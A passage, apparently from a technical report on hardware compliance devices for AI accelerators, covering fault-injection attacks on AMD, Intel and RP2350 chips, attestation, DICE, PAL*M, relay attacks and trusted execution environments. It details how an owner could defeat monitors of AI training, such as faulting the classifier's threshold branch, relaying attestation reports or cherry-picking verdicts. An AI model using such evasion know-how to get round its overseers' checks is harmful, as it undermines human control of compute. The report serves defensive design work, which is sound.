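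The attack needed a microcontroller (about $30) and a flash programmer (about $12). It worked on three generations of server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. After tuning, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

Once they controlled the Secure Processor, Buhren and Krachenfels could load firmware that decrypts the memory of cloud customers' protected virtual machines. They also extracted the keys the chip uses to sign attestation reports. An attacker could buy one processor, break it at home, and use its keys to sign false reports about a machine in a data centre they have never visited.

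AMD had tied its newer signing keys to firmware version numbers, so that an update would make previously stolen keys useless. But the attackers could give their firmware the highest possible version number, 255, and use the secrets this unlocked to derive the keys for every version. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead. Altered firmware would then get keys that no outsider trusts, although every harmless update would also change the keys. Designers of a compliance device should accept that inconvenience, since signed reports are the device's main output.

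*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) used the same fault to attack the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on AMD's Ryzen processors for desktops and laptops. The TPM stores keys and releases them only if the computer has started with the expected software. On many AMD machines it is firmware running on the Secure Processor. The equipment cost just under $200, more than half of it for test probes, and with practice the researchers could complete the attack on an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours.

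They extracted a secret unique to each chip, from which the firmware derives one key to encrypt the TPM's stored data and another to authenticate it. They could then read or change the data, and they defeated Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption in its default mode. They estimated that adding a four-digit PIN would delay an attacker by about half a second, compared with three and a half days on a separate TPM chip that limits guesses. Once an attacker has the chip's secret, they can repeat the rest of the attack in about 15 minutes without injecting another fault.

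A compliance device might protect its weight file in a similar way, with a MAC key derived from a secret in the chip. One successful fault would then let the owner produce altered weights with a valid tag, and the device would accept them even after it returned to genuine firmware. No update could replace the secret. The owner still could not forge an authority's signature on the weights, so a MAC should not replace that signature.

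### Plundervolt: a fault from software

An attacker can sometimes inject voltage faults without touching the machine. Intel processors let privileged software adjust their supply voltage to save power. In Plundervolt, published in 2020, Kit Murdock and colleagues used this control to attack SGX, Intel's system of enclaves, which are areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Lowering the voltage while an enclave was computing made it produce wrong results. Wrong results from some cryptographic operations reveal information about the key, and the researchers used them to recover keys. SGX's memory protection worked throughout, but it covered only the enclave's data and did not stop the attacker from changing the processor's voltage.

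Patches can stop software from changing the processor's voltage. But Buhren and Krachenfels recount that Zitai Chen and colleagues then defeated the patches with an attack called VoltPillager, in which they attached wires to the connection between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator and sent the commands directly. The patches still help a cloud customer worried about malicious software, but they do much less against an owner who can solder wires to the board. Both research teams think authenticating the commands would not help much either, because an attacker can replace the regulator.

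Accelerators also adjust their voltage and clock speed as their workload changes. A compliance device inside one should therefore have its own power supply and clock, or at least voltage and clock-speed limits that the owner's software cannot change.

### A chip with defences: the RP2350

The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024, is a useful test case because its designers expected fault attacks and gave it glitch detectors, random delays and a small coprocessor for redundant checks. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time programmable memory with secure boot switched on. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

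Raspberry Pi announced four winning entries in *Security through transparency* in January 2025. Three injected faults, and the fourth read the memory with laboratory equipment. The security company Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found another fault attack.

| Found by | Disturbance | Mistake by the chip | Why the detectors missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Loss of power to the one-time memory | Read a fixed test word in place of its security settings, and started with debug access open | They did not monitor that power supply |
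| Marius Muench | Dip in the supply voltage | Skipped an instruction in its restart code and ran unsigned code | Their calibration was for a faster clock than the one in use |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | Hashed a valid firmware image, then ran a different one | The laser affected too small an area |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Failed to lock a section of the one-time memory | The pulses affected too small an area |

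Keysight estimates that Cullen's attack needs well under $1,000 of equipment. Courdesses built his own laser system for less than €1,000, although laser attacks used to require an expensive laboratory. Finding the weaknesses took more effort. Muench describes months of work with many dead ends.

Repeating a known attack can be much cheaper. Keysight warns that someone could build a modchip, a small board that attaches to a device and injects these faults automatically, and says that modchips typically cost under $100. The microcontroller used in the AMD attack was also small enough to fit inside a server. For an owner of thousands of accelerators, $100 per chip would be a negligible expense. Ansari's point that laboratory attacks are too laborious to repeat across thousands of chips does not apply to a fault that a modchip can inject. The main obstacle would then be opening the enclosure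 of every device to reach the wiring.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists fixes for all four fault attacks in later revisions of the RP2350. Owners of existing chips can also switch off the features involved in Muench's and Hextree's attacks, but the other two attacks can only be fixed in new chips.

### What the defences do

Boot code can make these attacks harder by repeating each important check. It can also count completed steps, so that a skipped function leaves the total wrong. Similarly, it can confirm that each loop ran the right number of times. The RP2350's coprocessor does some of this in hardware and halts the chip if two values that should match differ.

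Hardened code also changes how it stores true and false. Programs normally represent false as 0 and true as 1, so flipping one bit changes the answer. Hardened code might instead use the 32-bit hexadecimal values 5A5A5A5A and A5A5A5A5, which differ in all 32 bits, and treat any other value as a sign of attack.

These measures work only if they cover the whole path. In the RP2350, the code that received a restart command was well hardened, but it passed the command to a shared function that assumed its inputs were safe, and Muench attacked that function. Cullen exploited a defence, a test word that the chip read alongside the security settings to confirm that the power was good. When power failed just after a test read, the memory kept returning the test word, and the chip read it as settings that happened to open debug access. A test word that meant "locked" when read as settings would have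 been safer.

Random delays make a fault harder to time because the attacker no longer knows exactly when the check will happen. They protect less if the attacker can measure the delay from outside the chip, and Hextree found that the RP2350's delays leaked through side channels.

Glitch detectors monitor the chip's electrical conditions and reset it when they look abnormal. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* measured how much the RP2350's detectors help against ordinary voltage glitches. IOActive tried to disrupt a simple counting loop. With the detectors effectively off, almost 14% of its best-tuned glitches succeeded. The second-lowest of the four sensitivity settings gave no useful protection, and the next still let nearly 7% through undetected. At the highest setting, about one attempt in 625,000 succeeded, an average of just under six hours per success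 at 30 attempts a second.

This is a large improvement. A real attack would also be harder than the test, in which a loop kept repeating the vulnerable instruction and gave the researchers an ideal timing signal. IOActive thinks that adding software countermeasures might make this type of glitch take several months. But the result applies only to disturbances the detectors can sense, and all four attacks in the table avoided the detectors. High sensitivity may also be hard to maintain beside an AI accelerator, whose power draw changes sharply in normal use. If these changes trigger the detectors, they will keep resetting expensive hardware.

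Large chip makers have also worked on detecting glitches. Jacob and colleagues report that Intel added detection circuits to the security engine in its processors. An Nvidia patent application from 2020 describes circuits that sit in separately powered parts of a chip and monitor each other's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels consider the idea promising but caution that some glitches might still go undetected. The application does not show that any Nvidia product contains these circuits.

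Lockstep duplicates the whole program rather than selected checks. Two cores run it, usually with one a few clock cycles behind the other, and a comparator stops the chip if their outputs differ. Because of the delay, a brief disturbance hits the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. But the cores normally share their inputs, so if both receive the same false setting from one-time memory, as in Cullen's attack, they will produce the same wrong result.

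### How much a second check is worth

If each attempt to fault a signature check succeeds with probability 0.001, slightly below the AMD results, an attacker needs 1/0.001 = 1,000 attempts on average. At one boot a second, that takes about 17 minutes.

Suppose the boot code makes two checks and the attacker has to fault both in the same boot. If the faults are independent, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*², or one in a million, and the expected time rises to a million seconds, about 11.6 days.

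Limiting failed boots helps even more. If the device locks permanently after ten failures, an attacker facing one check succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 1%. With two independent checks, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. The device has to record each attempt in permanent memory before making the check, or the attacker can cut the power before the failure is recorded.

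An owner with many devices can still defeat a single check with a lockout. Attacking 70 devices gives about a 50% chance of breaking at least one, but would disable nearly all the others. Losing that many devices would not be worthwhile just to free one accelerator, but it could be if the attacker extracted a secret that works on all of them. A faulty power supply could also use up the ten attempts and disable an honest owner's device. An authority could reset the counter after an inspection, but it would need inspectors nearby.

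The estimate for two checks depends heavily on the assumption that success at one is independent of success at the other. If an attacker who has faulted the first check then succeeds at the second 10% of the time, the expected wait is 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. At 50%, it is about 33 minutes.

Such correlation is likely because the two checks may be copies of the same code, in which case a disturbance that works on one will probably work on the other. They also run on the same chip at the same temperature, and the interval between them may be constant. An attacker can practise on a spare device until the timing is right. Hextree's attack on the RP2350 needed two precisely timed faults, yet it worked with what Raspberry Pi calls reasonable reliability. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how difficult it is to inject multiple faults.

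A single fault can also defeat both checks if they rely on the same data. Courdesses made the RP2350 hash a validly signed image he had supplied, while a different image was set to run. Because the hash came from the signed image, repeating the comparison would have given the same result. A second check adds more protection if it rereads the firmware from the location where it will run and computes a new hash.

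The average success rate can mislead even for a single check. Buhren and Krachenfels found that their successful attacks were not spread evenly over time, and they warn against using the success rate to calculate a worst case. A designer who promises that a device will resist attack for 11.6 days should have measured that time on the finished chip.

### Faults while the classifier is running

A fault could make a classifier give a wrong answer even if its stored weights are intact and the device has checked their hash. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, in long loops like the one that IOActive disrupted. A fault could end a loop early, so that the network processes only part of its input. It could also make the processor read an old set of measurements, so that the classifier labels an earlier workload instead of the current one.

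The size of the error depends on which bit the fault flips. Flipping the lowest bit of a typical 32-bit floating-point number changes it by less than one part in a million, so the verdict will almost certainly stay the same. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If that number is the final score for "inference", it will far exceed the score for "training".

The easiest target may be the firmware that acts on the neural network's output, rather than the network itself. The firmware compares the classifier's probability with a threshold and branches on the result, just as boot code does after checking a signature. If a fault makes the processor skip this branch, a job that the classifier rates 99% likely to be training can go unreported. The device's attestation would still correctly list the approved firmware, policy and weights.

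An attacker often has worse odds against repeated workload checks than at boot, where one success lasts until the next restart. Suppose a device classifies its workload once a minute during a 30-day training run, and an attacker tries to fault all 43,200 classifications with a 0.1% success rate. About 43 would change. The rest would still show training, and many of the failed attempts would crash the device and leave a record. A rule that relies on one decision, such as whether to unlock a large job, lacks this protection, so the device should repeat that decision several times, taking fresh measurements each time.

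A fault that changes the threshold or the copy of the weights in working memory may make every later result wrong until the device reloads them. Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, can have a similar effect. The device could detect some of these changes by regularly classifying a few test workloads with known answers, mixed in with real ones so that an attacker cannot tell when to stop interfering. It could also run the classifier twice and compare the results. The second run would take little compute for a small network that reads power measurements, but much more for a language model that checks instruction logs.

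## Runtime measurement and remote attestation

Secure boot and glitch detectors work inside the device, where a regulator or treaty partner cannot see whether they have succeeded. Measured boot produces the evidence these outsiders need by recording what the device loads. Each boot stage hashes the next stage and records the hash before starting it. Measured boot on its own will start any firmware, whereas secure boot refuses firmware that fails a check.

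A compliance device needs both secure boot and measured boot. With secure boot alone, an owner who got past the signature check would leave no evidence. Measured boot would record the change, along with conditions that the signature check allows, such as an open debug port or an old weight file that the device still accepts. But without secure boot, an altered classifier would run until somebody asked for a report, and the owner could delay answering.

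### The TPM's registers

On PCs and servers, the TPM, which also stores keys, usually keeps this record in a small set of registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, such as zero, when the machine restarts.

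Suppose a device loads its runtime firmware, its policy and its weights, whose hashes are *f*, *p* and *w*. The register changes three times:

1. R₁ = H(0 ‖ *f*)
2. R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ *p*)
3. R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ *w*)

An owner who loads altered weights with hash *w′* gets a different third value, H(R₂ ‖ *w′*). Loading the approved weights afterwards does not restore R₃, because it adds a fourth step and produces another value. To get back to R₃, the owner would have to find a measurement that hashes to it, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256. Loading the weights before the policy also gives a different value, H(H(R₁ ‖ *w*) ‖ *p*).

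A verifier cannot recover the three measurements from R₃, so the device also sends a log that lists them. The device can keep this log in ordinary memory because the verifier checks it by repeating the three computations. If the result differs from the signed register, the log is false or incomplete.

The weak point is the component that supplies the measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) notes that a TPM relies on another component to collect measurements and send them to it. If the TPM is a separate chip, an owner who controls its wiring could restart it alone and send it the approved hashes while the machine runs other software. A compliance device should therefore keep the registers that hold the measurements on the same chip as its boot ROM.

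### DICE and identities that depend on code

Many small chips have no TPM. For these, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, specifies a simpler mechanism called DICE in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). DICE makes a device's secret depend on the code it has loaded.

DICE starts from a random secret that is different in every chip. After a reset, only DICE can read this secret. It hashes the first code due to run and computes

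*C*₀ = H(secret ‖ H(first code))

DICE then erases its working copy of the secret, blocks access to the original until the next reset, and passes *C*₀ to the code it has just measured. Manufacturers may replace the plain hash with an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. According to the specification, this protects the secret better.

Later layers repeat the step. Each combines its own secret with the hash of the next layer's code:

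*C*ₙ₊₁ = F(*C*ₙ, H(code of layer *n*+1))

F is a one-way function, so a later layer cannot recover an earlier layer's secret. Each layer can derive a signing key pair from its secret, and the previous layer can certify the public key together with the hash of the code that holds the private key.

If an owner changes one byte of the firmware, the device derives a different secret and therefore different keys. The altered firmware may still run, but it cannot sign as the approved version. This is close to the repair that Buhren and Krachenfels suggested for AMD's processors, since firmware can report a false version number but cannot choose its own hash.

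Legitimate updates also change the keys. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* explains that changing one layer produces new secrets for that layer and all later ones, even if the later code is unchanged. This limits the damage from a leak. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* notes that if a bug exposes a layer's secret, patching the code automatically gives the device new keys.

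A designer could treat the weights as the last layer, so that the key that signs the classifier's verdicts would exist only while the approved weights were loaded. The device would then need a new certificate after every weight update. Alternatively, the runtime firmware could keep one key and list the weights' hash in each report. The first option is stricter, and it seems worthwhile because weights that stay fixed for months would need few new certificates.

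DICE has limits that matter when the owner is the attacker. The specification lets a manufacturer make DICE itself updatable, and such updates normally leave the derived secret unchanged. A verifier would then see the same identity before and after an update, and would have to trust the manufacturer's update process. Governments that do not trust each other's chip makers should insist on the version that cannot be updated. According to the specification, a device that leaks the secret of approved firmware may also be open to impersonation. A fault like the one in the laser attack on the RP2350, where the chip hashed one image and ran another, would give altered firmware the approved identity.

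### One attestation, step by step

Registers and derived keys are useful to an outsider only if the device can report them convincingly. Birkholz and colleagues wrote an attestation architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The architecture gives standard names to the parties in an attestation, and these names fit a compliance scheme fairly well.

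| RATS role | Task | Possible holder in a compliance scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its state | The compliance device |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The authority that approves firmware and weights |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | An inspectorate's server |
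| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A regulator, or a server that issues licences |

An attestation begins when the verifier sends the device a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The device collects its boot measurements, its policy hash, the root hash of its weights, its version numbers and the state of its debug port, then signs them together with the nonce.

The verifier first checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, which stops the owner from replaying an old report. It then checks the signature with the device's public key and follows a chain of certificates from that key up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts. Next, it compares the measurements with the reference values. If the firmware and policy match but the weights' hash belongs to a version that the authority has withdrawn, the verifier should reject the device, even though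 the signature is genuine and the report is accurate.

The relying party then decides what to do under its own policy. It might renew a licence, allow a few days for an update or send an inspector. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a manufacturer that releases a machine learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the customer's device passes attestation. An authority could distribute classifier weights in the same way, so that a device that failed attestation would not receive a readable copy.

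Two governments could each run their own verifier and reach their own conclusions, because anyone with the right public keys and reference values can check the same evidence.

A server contains many chips, and most have no direct connection to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier with a description of how they fit together. In flexHEG, the guarantee processor could be the lead attester for the accelerator and the network card.

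Components inside a server commonly exchange this evidence through SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, a standard from the industry group DMTF. The requesting component first agrees with the other on a protocol version and algorithms. It then fetches the other's certificate chain, sends a nonce and requests measurements. The other component returns the measurements in numbered blocks, such as one for the boot ROM and another for the firmware, with a signature that also covers the nonce. A compliance device could put the root hash of its weights in a separate block. The two components can also run a key exchange, signed with the device's key, to open an encrypted session.

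The boot ROM or an early boot stage measures the firmware, and the firmware then measures the weights, which load last. Malicious firmware could therefore load one file and report the hash of another. The verifier should check the firmware's measurement first and ignore the weights' hash if the firmware is not an approved version.

### Keeping firmware intact after boot

A measurement describes code as it was when loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug and changes the firmware in memory, the register keeps its old value and the device goes on sending acceptable reports.

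The main American guidance on protecting firmware is Special Publication 800-193, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), is organized around protection, detection and recovery. NIST announced the final version in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018).

Protection means that firmware changes only through signed updates and other software cannot interfere with critical firmware while it runs. If the device copies this firmware into working memory, other software must not be able to modify the copy. The draft also rules out less direct interference, such as stopping the firmware from running or changing the processor's mode.

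Detection means checking the firmware's signature or hash before the firmware runs. An attack that corrupts the firmware must not also corrupt the detector or the values it compares against. Recovery means restoring an authentic version. The draft calls for designers to keep a copy of the corrupted image where practical, which would help an inspector find out what an owner had attempted.

Regenscheid was mainly concerned with malware that destroys or takes over somebody else's computer, so the draft relies on the owner in places where a compliance device cannot. It exempts an authorised person who is physically present at the machine from the signed-update requirement, and it has a platform administrator approve changes to critical data. In a data centre, both people would work for the owner. A compliance device should drop the physical-presence exception and require the outside authority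 to sign changes to critical data, including the classifier's threshold.

The draft makes runtime checks optional, but a device that runs for months between restarts needs them. The simplest check is to periodically rehash the firmware in memory. A separate hardware block should do this, since altered firmware could skip the check or return the old hash.

Checks at fixed times are easy to avoid, because the attacker can restore the original code just before each one. Checks at random times are harder to avoid. If they come ten minutes apart on average, a change that lasts one minute has about a 10% chance of being detected, and one that lasts an hour has a 99.8% chance. An owner who needs a one-minute change every hour of a 30-day training run has a negligible chance of escaping detection all 720 times. This assumes that the attacker cannot tell when a check is about to start, but a rise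 in power use as the hashing begins could reveal it.

Hashing detects changed code but misses unchanged code that runs in the wrong order. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. An attacker who overwrites this address can make the processor jump between fragments of approved code, creating new behaviour without altering the firmware. One control-flow check against this, the shadow stack, keeps a second, protected copy of each return address and stops the program if the two differ. Others allow a jump only to destinations on a list prepared in advance. Neither kind of check would detect an attacker changing the classifier's threshold from 95% to 99.9%, because the program would still follow a permitted path. The device has to protect or re-measure such values separately.

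A watchdog is a timer that restarts the device unless the firmware resets it regularly. It catches firmware that has crashed or stalled, but malicious firmware can reset the timer just as easily. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger version, intended for malware that blocks updates and holds machines to ransom, in which the watchdog forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. In a compliance device, the timer should also stop the accelerator, since restarting the monitor would otherwise give the owner a few unmonitored seconds. The owner would then depend on the verifier's server and the network, so the deadline must be longer than ordinary outages.

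Even a well-timed check can fail if the device checks one copy of a file and uses another. If the firmware hashes the weight file on disk and then reads it again to load the weights, the owner can swap the file between the two reads. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Caliptra avoids it for firmware by checking and running the same protected copy, but large weight files may not fit in protected memory.

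### PAL\*M and reports about what a model did

The reports described so far concern a device's state. A regulator may also want to know which dataset a model was trained on, or which model produced a particular answer. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests to operations on large generative models. The system covers dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), evaluation, single answers and whole chat sessions.

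PAL\*M hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation and puts the hashes into a signed report. A report on a single answer contains hashes of the question, the model, the tokeniser (which converts text into numbers) and the answer. A report on fine-tuning links the hashes of the original model and the dataset to the hash of the resulting model. A verifier can combine several reports to show, for example, that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on an approved dataset. The developer does not have to hand over the dataset or the weights.

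The prototype runs on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia H100. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) run a whole virtual machine in memory that the host computer's software cannot read or change. The processor measures the virtual machine's image when it starts. Software inside the virtual machine later loads the model, hashes it, and places the hash in the attestation report, in a field reserved for such data, together with the verifier's challenge and the other hashes.

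The processor adds a MAC to the report. A separate protected program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks the MAC and replaces it with a digital signature that outsiders can verify. The signed report is direct evidence of the virtual machine's image but only indirect evidence of the weights' hash, because the verifier must also know that this image hashes models correctly.

PAL\*M includes the H100's own attestation of its firmware and configuration. An SPDM key exchange creates an encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU, so that later work goes to the GPU that supplied the evidence. In the prototype, an Nvidia service verifies the GPU's evidence. A government using this arrangement would have to trust Nvidia to run the service honestly as well as to build the chip.

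Training data brings back the gap between checking and use, because large datasets stay on an untrusted disk. Training also reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime, so the order doesn't affect the result. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, which reveals whether someone has swapped records on the disk. The method works only if the operation reads every record exactly once, and it adds roughly 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record.

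The increase in running time depends mostly on how much other work the operation involves. The increases below come from Chantasantitam and colleagues' timings, and the rows that involve a dataset use the version that leaves the dataset on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics for a text dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
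| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts with the same model | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations. It counts overhead as a share of total time, which produces smaller percentages, but the 50-prompt session still comes to 11.4% by that measure. The baseline already runs inside TDX, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

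Hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes about 27 seconds, which is nearly all the extra time for a single answer. Producing the signed evidence takes less than one second. This is encouraging for fixed weights, because a device that hashes them once and then keeps them where nobody can change them can reuse the hash in thousands of reports.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. It confirmed, among other things, that a verifier accepts a report only if the signing enclave produced it and the output came from the stated operation and input. The model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, assumes that the H100's hardware is genuine and works correctly, and excludes physical attacks such as probing the memory bus or swapping the GPU. These assumptions suit a cloud customer worried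 about malicious software on the host. An owner who can open the server can attempt both of these physical attacks, so for a compliance device the proof covers the protocol's messages but does not show that the hardware is secure.

The paper also deals with cherry-picking, in which an owner runs an operation several times and submits only the result they like. For single answers, it suggests that verifiers publish nonces that expire, or ask for reports on whole sessions. An owner could also cherry-pick a compliance classifier's verdicts by restarting the device whenever the classifier labels a job as training. Numbering every verdict with a counter that survives restarts would reveal any that are missing.

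### Relayed reports

A valid report shows that some genuine device holds a certified key and has reported an acceptable state, assuming nobody has stolen the key. The report does not show that the same device did the work the verifier cares about.

In a relay attack, an owner passes off one device's attestation report as another's. Suppose a company owns two accelerators, A and B, with built-in compliance devices. It leaves A in its approved state and disables the monitoring on B, which then trains a forbidden model. When the verifier sends a challenge intended for B, the company's network passes it to A. A signs an accurate report of its own state, and the company returns it as B's. The nonce is fresh and every certificate is valid. A nonce prevents replay, where an owner reuses an old report, but it doesn't prevent relaying because A produces a new report for each challenge.

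A register of devices helps with the simplest version, because A cannot answer in B's place if the verifier knows B's identity number and expects B's key. But the company could take the compliance device off B's board and keep it running beside an idle accelerator, where it would still answer correctly with its own key. The same problem arises with any accelerator that the authority has never registered. The report therefore needs a link to a place, a communication channel or a piece of work.

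A verifier can limit how far away a device could be by timing its response to a challenge. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Relaying the message can only add delay, which makes the device look farther away than it is. Signing the response also takes time, and to set a firm limit, the verifier must count all of the delay as possible travel. A five-millisecond signature therefore adds 750 kilometres to the maximum distance.

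This precision could be enough to show that a chip has not left a country or region, at least away from borders. O'Gara and colleagues discuss location checks as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to buyers barred by export controls. The checks cannot distinguish two racks in one building, because a signal covers ten metres in about 33 nanoseconds, far less than the normal variation in a network's response time.

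Linking the report to an encrypted channel is more precise. The device creates a key pair for an encrypted session and includes the public key in its signed report. Anyone can still relay the encrypted messages, but only the attested device can read them or reply. If a job's data can reach an accelerator only through that session, the attested device has to handle the job. PAL\*M protects the connection between its virtual machine and GPU in this way, and flexHEG's interlock would extend this protection to all of an accelerator's traffic.

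O'Gara and colleagues also propose encrypting the links between accelerators. Keys tied to particular chips could show which ones are working together and limit how many an owner can connect. A large training run depends on fast links between its chips, so this would make it difficult to add unregistered accelerators to a registered cluster. It would not affect a separate cluster entirely of unregistered chips, which would have to be found through inspections or sales records.

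PAL\*M links a report to the work itself by signing hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs together. A verifier who holds a finished model can then check whether its hash matches the one in the training report. However, the link covers only declared work, and a company would not ask for a report on a secret training run.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for undeclared work without relying on trusted hardware. They note that attestation can verify a workload's origin and isolation without revealing how a GPU's resources are used. Their verifier sends the GPU four types of puzzle based on fresh random numbers and times the answers. The first keeps many of the GPU's cores busy at once, and the second has steps that the GPU can only do in sequence. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which account for over 90%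 of the arithmetic in language models. The fourth tests whether data is in the GPU's own fast memory by hashing it at a speed that slower memory elsewhere could not match.

A GPU that is secretly training a model has less capacity left for the puzzles and should answer late. Monfared and colleagues present these delays as heuristic signals, not proof of usage. They argue that the matrix puzzles are hard to offload to an ordinary processor, a smaller GPU or a distant cloud. An owner could still mount a relay attack by sending the puzzles to an idle GPU of the same model in the next rack. The verifier could challenge every registered GPU at once so that none is free to answer for another, but an unregistered GPU could still do so. Frequent puzzles also use power and take up computing time that a compliant owner would rather sell.

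Of these links, the encrypted channel connects a compliance device most firmly to the accelerator it monitors, provided that the interlock is the only route for data. Timed puzzles could serve as an occasional independent check because they work without the keys and certificates that the rest of the scheme depends on.

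## How trusted execution environments isolate weights on CPUs and GPUs

A signed report can show which weights a device loaded, but the device must then keep the owner's software away from them, even though that software often runs on the same processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that customers can rent a computer without trusting the company that runs it. In a compliance scheme, the authority that approves the weights would be in the customer's position and the chip owner in the cloud company's.

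### Access control and memory encryption

A processor can isolate memory by recording the owner of each page, usually a 4-kilobyte block, and blocking access by anything else. This is fast, but it only stops requests that pass through the processor, so someone who connects equipment to the memory chips can still read them directly. To prevent that, the memory controller can encrypt data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it when it returns. Data inside the processor stays in plaintext, because ordinary circuits cannot calculate with encrypted numbers.

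Encryption does not stop an attacker from changing data, as AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) showed. From 2016, SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer, did not have. But the hypervisor still decided which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses referred to. The attack in *SEVerity* (2021) used this control to make a protected virtual machine run injected code without breaking the encryption. AMD's current version, SEV-SNP, adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and where the page belongs, and the hardware checks this table when it translates an address.

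Intel SGX protects parts of programs, while Intel TDX protects whole virtual machines. Nvidia Confidential Computing, introduced with the H100, extends a virtual machine's protection to a GPU, but it needs a system such as TDX or SEV-SNP on the CPU.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia Confidential Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit protected | Part of one program, called an enclave | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | A GPU assigned to a protected virtual machine |
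| Who is shut out | Operating system, hypervisor, other programs | Hypervisor, host operating system, other virtual machines | Hypervisor, host operating system, other virtual machines | Host software and anyone watching the link to the CPU |
| What is encrypted | Enclave memory | The virtual machine's memory and saved registers | The virtual machine's memory and saved registers | Traffic with the CPU, and on the B200 traffic between GPUs |
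| Integrity check | MACs and a hash tree on early chips, access control on newer server chips | Page ownership, with an optional MAC on each small block of memory | Page ownership, with no MAC | MACs and counters on transfers, access control in GPU memory |
| Outside the threat model | Denial of service, most side channels | Denial of service, advanced physical attacks | Denial of service, active physical attacks on memory, some side channels | Denial of service, opening the chip package |

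Intel introduced SGX in 2015, mainly for desktop computers, where it could protect a film company's keys from the computer's owner. That purpose is close to compliance. Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors in 2021 but kept it in server chips.

An SGX enclave also contains little besides the program it protects, whereas a protected virtual machine contains an entire operating system, and anyone with administrator rights inside it can read or change the weights. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that these people can include the cloud provider's staff. An administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to manage applications, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine as its most privileged user. An authority would have to block every such means of access before it trusted a virtual machine with a classifier.

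None of the four systems guarantees availability, so a compliance scheme would still need something like flexHEG's interlock to halt the accelerator when the classifier stops responding.

The meaning of "protected" also varies between commercial deployments. Nvidia documents one type for AI laboratories that run dedicated machines, in which the laboratory's own host software and administrators remain trusted. This would protect the laboratory from the company it rents from, but it would not protect a regulator from the laboratory.

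### From an encrypted file to a running classifier

Suppose an authority encrypts a classifier's weights and lets the owner keep the file on an ordinary disk. The classifier will run on an H100, next to a server processor with TDX or SEV-SNP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of Nvidia's unpublished design by recording traffic between its drivers and the GPU and comparing the results with patents and open-source code.

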